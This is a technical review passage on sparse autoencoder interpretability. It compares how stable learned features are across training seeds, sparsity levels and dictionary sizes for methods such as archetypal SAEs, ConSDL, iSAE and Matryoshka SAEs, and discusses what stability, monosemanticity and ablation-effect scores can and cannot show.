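In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung published a rebuttal, objecting mainly to how training starts. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each atom starts as the corresponding cluster centre. K-means gives the same centres if its data and seed stay the same. All archetypal runs therefore began with the same dictionary and differed only in their encoders and the order of the data, while every TopK run began with its own random atoms.

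To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the averaging, Brzozowski and Chung used the public example code for the archetypal SAE, which trains on DINOv2 patches from photographs of rabbits. The table gives their distance between two runs, and 1 minus that distance, which is comparable to the stability score:

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance | 1 − distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
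| TopK | random, different in each run | 0.433 | 0.567 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | cluster centres, same in each run | 0.243 | 0.757 | 54.2% |
| TopK | cluster centres, same in each run | 0.068 | 0.932 | 57.0% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the shared centres was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the activations slightly better. Switching off the constraint in the archetypal SAE gave exactly the same figures as the last row, but the two models do the same calculation without the constraint, so this is not additional evidence.

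In the table, the archetypal runs also drifted apart, from a distance of 0 at the start to 0.243 at the end. Brzozowski and Chung say that the limit δ keeps runs close together, but δ limits only the correction Λ. The weights in W also change, and moving weight from one centre to another can change an atom's direction a lot. This may be why the constrained runs ended further apart than the unconstrained ones.

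### Agreement and convergence

Two runs can agree at the end of training because they stayed close to a shared initialization, or because training on the data led them to the same dictionary from different initializations. Only the second is evidence that the data determine the features. Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for any agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence from different initializations.

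Measuring the distance between runs throughout training shows which of the two has happened. One test did this on the language model Pythia-160M, using 4,096 atoms, k = 20 and the average distance from each atom to its best match. Two archetypal runs with a shared start stayed at a distance of about 0 throughout. When the archetypal runs started from different random weights, the distance fell from 0.88, about the chance level, to 0.35. Two TopK runs with random starts ended at 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

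Runs with a shared start can still learn different features. In a second experiment on the same language model, with different text and a different training length, archetypal runs with a shared start ended 0.170 apart under one-to-one matching.

The rebuttal gives stronger evidence about the cause of the high score than about the value of the constraint. Its image experiment covers one class of photographs and one set of hyperparameters, and its SAEs explain under 60% of the variance, compared with 89% in the original study. Its test of archetypal SAEs from different starting points covers only a language model, and the result may depend on how the random weights were spread. If atoms start as nearly even averages of thousands of centred cluster centres, they start close to zero and far from any cluster, which could explain some of the slow convergence.

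A fairer test on images would run K-means with a new seed for every SAE, so that each SAE starts from sensible but different atoms. Choi and colleagues left the archetypal SAE out of a comparison on CLIP and DINOv2 because they could not find settings that gave stable results.

Starting from the same centres is still useful in practice, because two laboratories that do so will get similar dictionaries and can compare individual features. But it would also inflate the measured stability across sparsity levels, as a shared seed can.

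### Searching for the code of each patch

A one-pass encoder scores each atom separately, regardless of how much of the activation the other active atoms already reconstruct. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the encoder directions equal the atoms, a patch with the activation (0.8, 0.6) gives pre-activations of 0.8 and 1. A TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps both and reconstructs (1.6, 0.6), although the second atom alone would be exact. Training could find encoder directions that avoid this mistake for two atoms, but no single matrix can avoid it for every combination of thousands of overlapping atoms.

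Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), looks for the best code for each activation separately:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

It starts with an empty code and improves it in small steps. Leaving out a momentum term that speeds up the search, each step is

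$$z \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; z + \eta\left[W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}(x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}z) - \lambda\right]\right)$$

where η is the step size. The part in round brackets is what the current code leaves unexplained. An atom's value rises if the atom fits this remainder by more than λ, and falls otherwise. In the example above, with λ = 0.1, the search ends at the code (0, 0.9).

The value 0.9 is too low because the L1 penalty shrinks it. ConSDL keeps the same atoms active and refits their values without the penalty, which gives (0, 1). It then updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. It also penalizes pairs of atoms that are active on the same patch and have a cosine similarity above a set margin, to keep the dictionary from filling up with near-copies.

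### Results on synthetic data

TopK SAEs failed to recover large synthetic dictionaries even with the correct k, as an earlier section described. Those tests belong to a set of 16 that combine four dictionary sizes with four degrees of imbalance in how often each atom occurs. Across all 16, the mean cosine similarity between true and learned atoms ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for ConSDL and from 0.18 to 0.98 for TopK.

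ConSDL also worked even when the sparsity level was wrong. On the most unbalanced data, its codes used between 103 and 128 atoms on average, although the inputs contained no more than 60. The match with the true atoms was still between 0.92 and 0.95.

These data suit ConSDL because every input is an exact sum of a few atoms with positive weights, as the method assumes. Choi and colleagues also chose the atoms independently of each other, so the tests don't show whether ConSDL avoids merging features that tend to occur together.

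### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

For the image tests, Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL and six types of SAE on activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP and DINOv2. They used three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds for each combination. The seed changed the starting weights as well as the order of the data, so these runs had to converge from different starts. The table gives the cross-seed agreement of atoms (mean cosine after one-to-one matching) and of codes (mean correlation between the activations of matched atoms), averaged over all sizes and levels:

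| Method | Main difference | Atoms, CLIP | Atoms, DINOv2 | Codes, CLIP | Codes, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | L1 penalty | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| TopK | fixed k | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | k varies by patch | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | several dictionary sizes at once | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MP-SAE | picks atoms one by one | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
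| iSAE | regularised atoms, signed codes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ConSDL | searches for each code | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

ConSDL's headline gains of 17.6% for atoms and 35.9% for codes are relative to the average of the six SAEs, and they include results from two language models. Matryoshka's low scores lower that average, and without them the gain for atoms would be about 12%. Against the strongest SAE on each measure, the gains are only 1.9% for atoms and 13.3% for codes. ConSDL's main advantage is that it does well on both measures, while MP-SAE and iSAE come close on atoms but are far behind on codes.

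The size of ConSDL's gain in code agreement is uncertain. For CLIP with 12,288 atoms and about 128 active features, the paper reports ConSDL's agreement as 0.66 in one table and 0.74 in another. TopK has 0.50 in both, so the gain in that setting is either 0.16 or 0.24.

Choi and colleagues also chose the settings unevenly. ConSDL and the ReLU SAE have no fixed k, so they considered settings within 15% of the target L0 and kept the one with the highest product of atom agreement and share of usable atoms. This tunes both methods on a score that the comparison reports. In the one case where they published a range of alternatives, several other choices also beat the best SAE.

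### The effect of sparsity level and dictionary size

The averages hide large differences between settings. These are the cross-seed scores for atoms on CLIP:

| Atoms | Method | L0 ≈ 32 | L0 ≈ 64 | L0 ≈ 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | TopK | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 3,072 | ConSDL | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 6,144 | TopK | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 6,144 | ConSDL | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 12,288 | TopK | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
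| 12,288 | ConSDL | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

For TopK, the most stable sparsity level depends on dictionary size. With 3,072 atoms, agreement is highest at k = 32, but with 12,288 atoms it is lowest there. The share of atoms in use doesn't explain this. About 1% of atoms are active per patch in three TopK settings (3,072 atoms with k = 32, 6,144 with k = 64 and 12,288 with k = 128), but agreement falls from 0.80 to 0.74 to 0.56 across them. Image models, too, therefore need a separate cross-seed baseline for each sparsity level, and also for each dictionary size.

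ConSDL improves little on TopK where TopK is already stable. On DINOv2 with 3,072 atoms and about 32 active features, both score 0.90. With 12,288 atoms at the same sparsity level, ConSDL scores 0.75 and TopK 0.50. On CLIP with 12,288 atoms, however, MP-SAE scores higher than ConSDL for atoms at the two lower sparsity levels.

However, MP-SAE's score needs a correction because many of its atoms are near-copies of one another. On DINOv2, 38% of its 12,288 atoms are duplicates. If two dictionaries both contain many copies of a common feature, the copies are easy to pair, which raises the average.

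The same thing happened when Choi and colleagues removed parts of ConSDL. On CLIP with 12,288 atoms, the version without the similarity penalty scored 0.85, against 0.78 for the full method. But this version contained 5,564 duplicates, while the full method had one. After they removed its near-copies, which made up 41% of the dictionary, its score fell to 0.78. The penalty thus lets the dictionary hold many more distinct atoms without making them more or less stable.

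ConSDL is slower than TopK because it searches for every code. With 12,288 atoms on CLIP, it takes about ten times as long to train on a patch and 23 times as long to compute a code after training. It also reconstructs less accurately at about 128 active features, with an R² of 92% against 96% for TopK.

### Do ConSDL's features survive a change in sparsity?

Choi and colleagues also matched small dictionaries with about 32 active features to large ones with about 128. They changed dictionary size and sparsity together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it shows that stability across seeds doesn't always carry over to other settings.

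One ConSDL atom in the small CLIP dictionary responds to golden retrievers. In the large dictionary, it corresponds to six atoms for features such as fur, tails and puppies, and their cosine similarities to the original atom are only 0.65 to 0.75. The TopK and ReLU SAEs keep nearly the same retriever atom in both dictionaries, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99.

Splitting was common with ConSDL. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of its reproducible atoms (those with a cross-seed cosine of at least 0.7) in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one. The range was 12% to 37% for ReLU, and the shares were much lower for TopK. ConSDL's features are more repeatable at a given setting but seem to split more readily when the setting changes. A one-to-one score between the two dictionaries would count much of this splitting as instability, even if the narrower features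 are accurate.

### Regularising the atoms

Another approach keeps the fast encoder and changes the geometry of the dictionary. The iSAE, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) introduced in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, penalises dictionaries in which two different sparse codes give almost the same reconstruction. The penalty pushes the dictionary towards

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert z \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert W_{\text{dec}}z \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\lVert z \rVert_2^2$$

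for all sparse codes z, with a small ε. Applied to the difference between two codes, which is itself sparse, this means that the reconstructions differ by about as much as the codes do. An activation then can't have two very different codes that both fit it exactly. Like the condition of Donoho and Elad, this restricts only the codes for a given dictionary.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, the iSAE's atoms agreed better than TopK's on both image models, by 0.08 on CLIP and 0.04 on DINOv2. The regularisation may not explain all of this gain, because the iSAE also allows negative codes, so one atom can replace two opposite atoms in a TopK SAE. The low scores for the iSAE's codes are also doubtful, because it has two published values, 0.37 and 0.59, in the CLIP setting where ConSDL also has two. The higher value would put the iSAE ahead of TopK.

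Brzozowski and Chung have proposed a constraint on the encoder as well, called aligned training, which fixes the dot product of each atom and its encoder direction at 1. Ignoring biases, an activation equal to an atom then gives that atom a pre-activation of exactly 1, the correct value. They report better cross-seed stability, better reconstruction and fewer dead features, but they mention the method only briefly in their rebuttal and give no results for it on images there.

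### Training for several sizes or sparsity levels at once

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionary sizes together. Its atoms have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested parts of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here x̂_{1:m} is the reconstruction from only the first m atoms, and M is the set of sizes m. The first atoms have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which should keep general features from splitting into narrow ones.

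Matryoshka training did not make the dictionaries more stable. Choi and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest atom agreement of the seven methods they tested on both image models. Agreement was averaged over the whole dictionary, so the general atoms at the front could still be more stable than the rest. But the dictionary's broad structure also changed between runs. When they grouped the atoms for CLIP by direction and compared the group sizes across seeds, the rank correlation was 0.22 for Matryoshka and 0.95 for ConSDL.

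Letting the number of active features adapt to each patch did not help either. BatchTopK does this while holding the average fixed, and its atoms agreed less than TopK's on both image models, by 0.11 on CLIP and 0.08 on DINOv2. The two rules barely differed on the two language models.

An SAE can also be trained for several values of k at once, for instance by adding up the errors of reconstructions that use the largest 16, 32 and 64 entries of the same code. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach on a language model. It reports gains in reconstruction and interpretability, not in feature stability.

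Such an SAE has only one dictionary, so its atoms are identical at every sparsity level. Like agreement that comes from a shared starting point, this agreement is not evidence that the data lead to the same features at each level. Only a comparison between seeds, or with SAEs trained at a single k, could provide such evidence.

Joint training can also carry errors from a low k over to a higher one. In the earlier toy case, the two candidates are the separated dictionary {a, b} and the merged dictionary {a, (a + b)/√2}. Suppose b sometimes occurs alone and training sums the errors at k = 1 and k = 2. With the best possible codes, the separated dictionary has an error of 1 on a + b at k = 1 and no other errors. The merged one has an error of 0.5 on b alone at each k, for a total of 1. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower total error whenever a + b is more common than b alone, whereas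 the separated one would always have the lower error if training used only k = 2.

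## Are stable features better features?

Stability only rules out features that arise by chance in a single training run. A stable feature can still mix several concepts, explain little of the activation or mean nothing to a person. On image models, other tests of quality agree only partly with stability, and the method with the highest stability score on DINOv2 did worst at recognising known objects.

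### The argument from repetition

If two SAEs start from different random weights and still learn the same feature, the cause must be something the two runs share. Researchers hope it is the model under study.

How much a repeated feature proves depends on how often false features repeat. Let q be the share of an SAE's features that reflect the model, p₁ the probability that such a feature reappears in another run, and p₀ the same probability for all other features. Bayes' rule then gives

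$$P(\text{reflects the model} \mid \text{reappears}) = \frac{q\,p_1}{q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0}$$

With q = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.1, a feature that reappears has a 90% probability of reflecting the model. If p₀ is 0.8 instead, the probability is only 53%, barely above the 50% before the test.

False features that come from the starting weights should rarely reappear in runs with different seeds. But those runs still share the training images, encoder design, sparsity rule and k, and errors from these sources repeat in every run. In the earlier toy case with inputs a and a + b, only the merged dictionary has zero error at k = 1, so every SAE that trains well at k = 1 learns the merged atom, which would be perfectly stable across seeds. Retraining at k = 2 is a harder test because the new runs don't share the k = 1 limit that caused the mistake.

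A control experiment on language models supports the argument. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. A large share of the features reappeared in nearly every run on the trained model, but this share was far smaller on the random copy. Automatically written explanations of the random copy's features could still get high scores, so measuring stability revealed a failure that those scores did not.

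### Stable dictionaries with poor features

An untrained dictionary can be perfectly stable even though its atoms contain no information about what the images show. Suppose a researcher gives each pixel of an 8 × 8 greyscale patch two atoms, one for brighter and one for darker, for a total of 128. This dictionary is the same for every seed and every k, so its stability score is 1. Every atom also has a Hoyer score of 1.

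Reconstruction error might not reveal the flaw in this dictionary. If the patches are whitened and their pixel values are Gaussian, keeping the 10 of 64 values with the largest magnitudes explains about 57% of the variance, and keeping the top 50 explains 99%.

Semi-NMF, one of the matrix factorisation methods that Fel and colleagues tested on DINOv2, is a less artificial case. Its stability score is 0.925, against 0.542 for TopK, but its R² is only 67.4%, so it leaves about three times as much variance unexplained as TopK does.

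Part of its high score may also come from how its atoms are arranged. Fel and colleagues report the stable rank of each dictionary, which is normally the total squared length of all atoms divided by the part that lies along their most common direction. It is 5.4 for Semi-NMF, 5.9 for the archetypal SAE and 142 for TopK, so that one direction accounts for 19%, 17% and 0.7% of the squared length, respectively. When atoms cluster around a few directions, even unrelated ones have fairly high cosines, so the chance level of about 0.14 for random atoms is too low for the two most stable of these dictionaries. Fel and colleagues count a low stable rank as a merit because related concepts may share directions, and it can be one, but it also makes matching easier.

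A high R² doesn't prove that features are good either. In the synthetic test by Dhimoïla and colleagues, a standard SAE and their modified SAE both explained at least 99% of the variance. But the standard SAE was worse at identifying when the true features were active, with an agreement score of 0.29 compared with 0.52 for the modified SAE.

### Do the atoms match a classifier's directions?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries contain directions that a model is known to use. An image classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and the model scores a class by the dot product of that vector with the activation. For each class vector v, the test finds the atom d with the highest dot product and averages the result over all C classes:

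$$\text{Plausibility} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \max_j \; v_i \cdot d_j$$

A score of 1 means that every class vector has an exact counterpart in the dictionary. The test covers three classifiers: two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT). DINOv2 is not among them, since it learned without labels. These are the scores for the smallest and largest dictionaries, with the archetypal SAE's correction limit δ set to 1:

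| Model | TopK, 512 atoms | Archetypal, 512 atoms | TopK, 32k atoms | Archetypal, 32k atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

With large dictionaries, the archetypal SAE scores far higher on all three models. TopK's score on ConvNeXt hardly changes with dictionary size and is not much above chance. In 2,048 dimensions, chance is about 0.08 for 512 random atoms and 0.10 for 32,000 atoms.

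The archetypal SAE has an advantage in this test that is separate from its stability. Training a classifier rewards a high dot product between a class's weight vector and the activations of that class, so the two tend to point in similar directions. Archetypal atoms are close to averages of real activations, so the cluster centres from which training starts might score well before the SAE has learned anything. Fel and colleagues compare the archetypal SAE only with TopK in this test.

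The score also depends on at most 1,000 of the 32,000 atoms (3%), because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. It does not measure the rest, including any features for parts, textures or shadows.

### Can the features identify objects in a collage?

Another benchmark from the same paper uses collages made for the test, so the objects in each image are known. Each of the 12 datasets has 2,000 collages of four different objects, such as gems, chosen from a set of 9 to 20. A pretrained model turns each collage into a single activation, and these activations are used to train an SAE with as many atoms as the set has objects. For each object, the test finds the feature and activation threshold that best predict whether a collage contains it. The score is the average accuracy of these predictions.

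The table compares the accuracy on DINOv2 with the stability scores from the earlier experiment:

| Method | Stability | Collage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 0.801 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 0.814 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.710 | 0.805 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.830 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 0.765 |

Without its correction term, the archetypal SAE reached 0.948.

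These accuracies overstate how well the features detect objects, because a feature that is never active can still score well. A given object is missing from 56% of the collages in a dataset with nine objects, and from 80% in a dataset with 20. If the 12 datasets are spread evenly over that range, always predicting "absent" gives an average accuracy of about 0.71. Under that assumption, TopK closes 36% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, and the archetypal SAE closes 81%.

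The archetypal SAE's lead is large, but stability does not explain it. Semi-NMF and Convex NMF are about as stable, but Semi-NMF is only slightly more accurate than the ordinary SAEs, and Convex NMF is less accurate. The rank correlation between stability and collage accuracy is only 0.09. This is weak evidence in either direction because it covers only six methods, and the stability scores come from different dictionaries than the accuracy scores. Those dictionaries had 2,000 atoms and were trained on photographs.

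The main objection to the archetypal SAE's stability score is that all its runs start from the same dictionary. This objection is weaker here because the benchmark compares each dictionary with known objects, so agreement between runs can't raise the benchmark score. But starting from cluster centres could still help the SAE find the objects, and the comparison doesn't include a TopK SAE that starts from them.

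### Sparsity and monosemanticity

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this by how similar the images are that activate a feature. A separate model, here DINOv2, gives each image n an embedding, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images n and m. The feature's activations aₙ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, serve as weights:

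$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs, but a rarely active feature could then never reach the scores of 0.9 and above that the paper reports.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people saw the top images of two features and chose the more focused set. The majority choice matched the score in 79% of cases. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores were almost equal to 94% when they were far apart.

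Pach and colleagues conclude that sparser codes and larger dictionaries both give more monosemantic features. Their main comparison, on CLIP class tokens, varies the dictionary size and keeps k at 20. After layer 22, the best feature of a BatchTopK SAE had a monosemanticity score of 0.66 when the dictionary had as many atoms as the activation has dimensions, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The largest dictionary also had 64 times as many chances to contain a feature with a very high score.

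Some of the effect of sparsity could be similarly mechanical. With 65,536 atoms and k = 20, the average feature is active on 0.03% of images, or 15 out of 50,000. With k = 100, it is active on 76. Fifteen images can easily all show the same kind of object, and a feature that is active only on two near-identical photographs scores almost 1. A higher score at low k therefore doesn't prove that the features became cleaner, unless the features being compared are active on the same number of images.

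An SAE can also score well on monosemanticity and poorly on stability. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several dictionary sizes at once, had the best monosemanticity scores overall in this study, but Choi and colleagues found that their atoms agreed least between seeds. The two studies used different CLIP activations, and the monosemanticity figures above cover only the best features, while stability is averaged over all of them. Even so, a researcher who chose an SAE by one measure could easily pick the worst by the other.

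### Comparison with human annotations

The monosemanticity score can show that a feature's images look alike, but not which concept they share. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare features of CLIP and DINOv2 with labels people gave the images. They treat a feature as on or off for each image and measure its overlap with a label using the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall.

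One label can correspond to several features. Suppose four images show a striped belly, and one feature is active on two of them and another on the other two. Each feature alone has an F₁ of 0.67, but together they have an F₁ of 1. The method therefore builds a group of features one at a time, adding whichever best covers the images the group still misses, and stops when F₁ no longer rises. Large dictionaries offer more candidates, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

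A feature can overlap with a label because it responds to something that often appears alongside what the label describes, such as the branches on which striped birds sit. To test for this, the researchers made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute or object, such as a plain and a striped belly. The matched features should switch on when the attribute or object appears and off when it disappears.

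Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed images, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Of all the measures they tried, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They also suspect that collages are visually too simple to test large SAEs.

Choi and colleagues found that cross-seed agreement also mostly falls as dictionaries grow. On average, then, smaller dictionaries do better on stability and on the response to changed images, while larger ones do better on monosemanticity. These averages do not show that, within one dictionary, the features that reappear across seeds are also the ones that respond correctly.

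### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

All the matching scores so far compare the features themselves. Li instead compares what happens to the vision model when each of two matched features is removed. The test subtracts a feature's contribution from every patch at one layer, runs the remaining layers and records the change δ in the output. It then does the same with the matched feature from an SAE with another seed, which gives a change δ′. The output error is

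$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with sums over 500 images that the SAEs did not train on. Li counts the effects as the same if the error is at most 0.25. A second effect that points in the same direction as the first but is half as large just passes.

Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in each setting and tested 2,560 matched pairs. The table also gives the share of pairs in which both the atoms and the encoder directions have a cosine above 0.7:

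| Layer and dictionary size | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect | Same effect among pairs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 atoms | 20.0% | 11.9% | 59% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 6,144 atoms | 50.8% | 40.5% | 80% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 atoms | 78.8% | 69.9% | 89% |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 atoms | 52.3% | 41.3% | 79% |

Two features nearly always need a high cosine to have the same effect, but a high cosine does not guarantee it. In the three settings that Li had not used to develop the test, every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the atoms. At DINOv2 layer 6, two in five of the pairs above 0.7 failed. The thresholds that best predicted the outcome were 0.71 for the encoder directions and 0.96 for the atoms, which means the atoms could be at most 16 degrees apart.

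The passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random atoms, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

The difference between layers 6 and 11 may be partly due to sparsity. Li used the same penalty weight everywhere, but it left 552 features active on an average patch at layer 6 and only 76 at layer 11 with the smaller dictionary. The SAEs with the least sparse codes also had the fewest close matches. Training at several sparsity levels on the same layer would separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of the layer.

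The six layers after layer 6 explain little of the low share there. Comparing what the two features add at layer 6, without running the later layers, correctly predicted the outcome for all but 34 of the 2,560 pairs. But Li also found one pair at layer 11 that looked the same at the layer (error 0.18) and differed in the output (error 0.45), and this difference persisted on new images. Comparing features at the layer is therefore good for screening, but it can miss a real difference.

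Feature splitting doesn't explain most of the failures either. Li tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. This worked for two of the 2,048 pairs at layer 6 that did not have both cosines above 0.7.

A pair that passes may still not represent a meaningful concept. For example, two SAEs that learned the same merged atom with the same codes would pass with zero error. Li tried to name the features using object outlines in the test images, but more than 90% remained unnamed, so it is still unclear whether features with the same effect also have a clear meaning.

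### Unstable atoms can share a subspace

A low matching score can also understate how similar two runs are, because they could learn atoms that span the same space but point in different directions. For example, the atoms (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½) span the same four-dimensional space as the four standard basis vectors. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count no features as shared.

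*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* presents evidence that this happens in language models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia), but it doesn't cover image models. In the main experiment, the researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms and k = 64 on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other runs contained a match, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

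The unstable atoms occupied an effective 59% to 65% of the space's dimensions, against about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms described the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as their own. Some overlap is inevitable with subspaces this large, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains on average 60% of any vector's squared length.

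A synthetic experiment shows how such a pattern can arise. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of them lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. A feature in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can represent the same plane.

The study also provides the most direct evidence that stable features are better, at least in GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This ratio roughly corrects for how rarely unstable features are active. Stable features also had more accurate automatic explanations. Unstable features more often responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

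Deleting every unstable feature would still be a mistake. When the researchers built a new SAE from the most stable features of many runs and trained it a little further, some of its features became less stable, which suggests that less repeatable directions are useful for reconstruction. Stability also varied with the sparsity level. As k rose from 32 to 80, the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12% while the explained variance improved from 86% to 90%, so choosing k by stability alone would favour the SAE with the worst reconstruction.

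### What each score can support

A high Hoyer score means only that a few of an atom's entries hold most of its magnitude in the chosen basis, and a low score is not a defect. If atoms at two sparsity levels have equal scores, they are equally concentrated by this measure, but they may not be the same atoms.

A high matching score between runs with independent starting points is evidence that the data and the training method together determine the atoms. To attribute the features to the vision model, a researcher also has to vary the method, including k, and train on a control such as a model with random weights. A low score is a reason to be cautious about naming individual features or comparing them between studies. Before concluding that the runs learned different things, a researcher has to rule out dead, rare and surplus atoms as the cause and check whether the atoms span the same subspace.

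If two features pass an effect test, a researcher can use either one to remove the feature from that layer, on images like those tested. For model editing, this is the strongest of the three kinds of agreement. Researchers should not treat a pair that fails as the same feature for this purpose, however close its atoms are. Neither result shows what the feature means, which researchers still need to test against labels or with controlled changes to the image.
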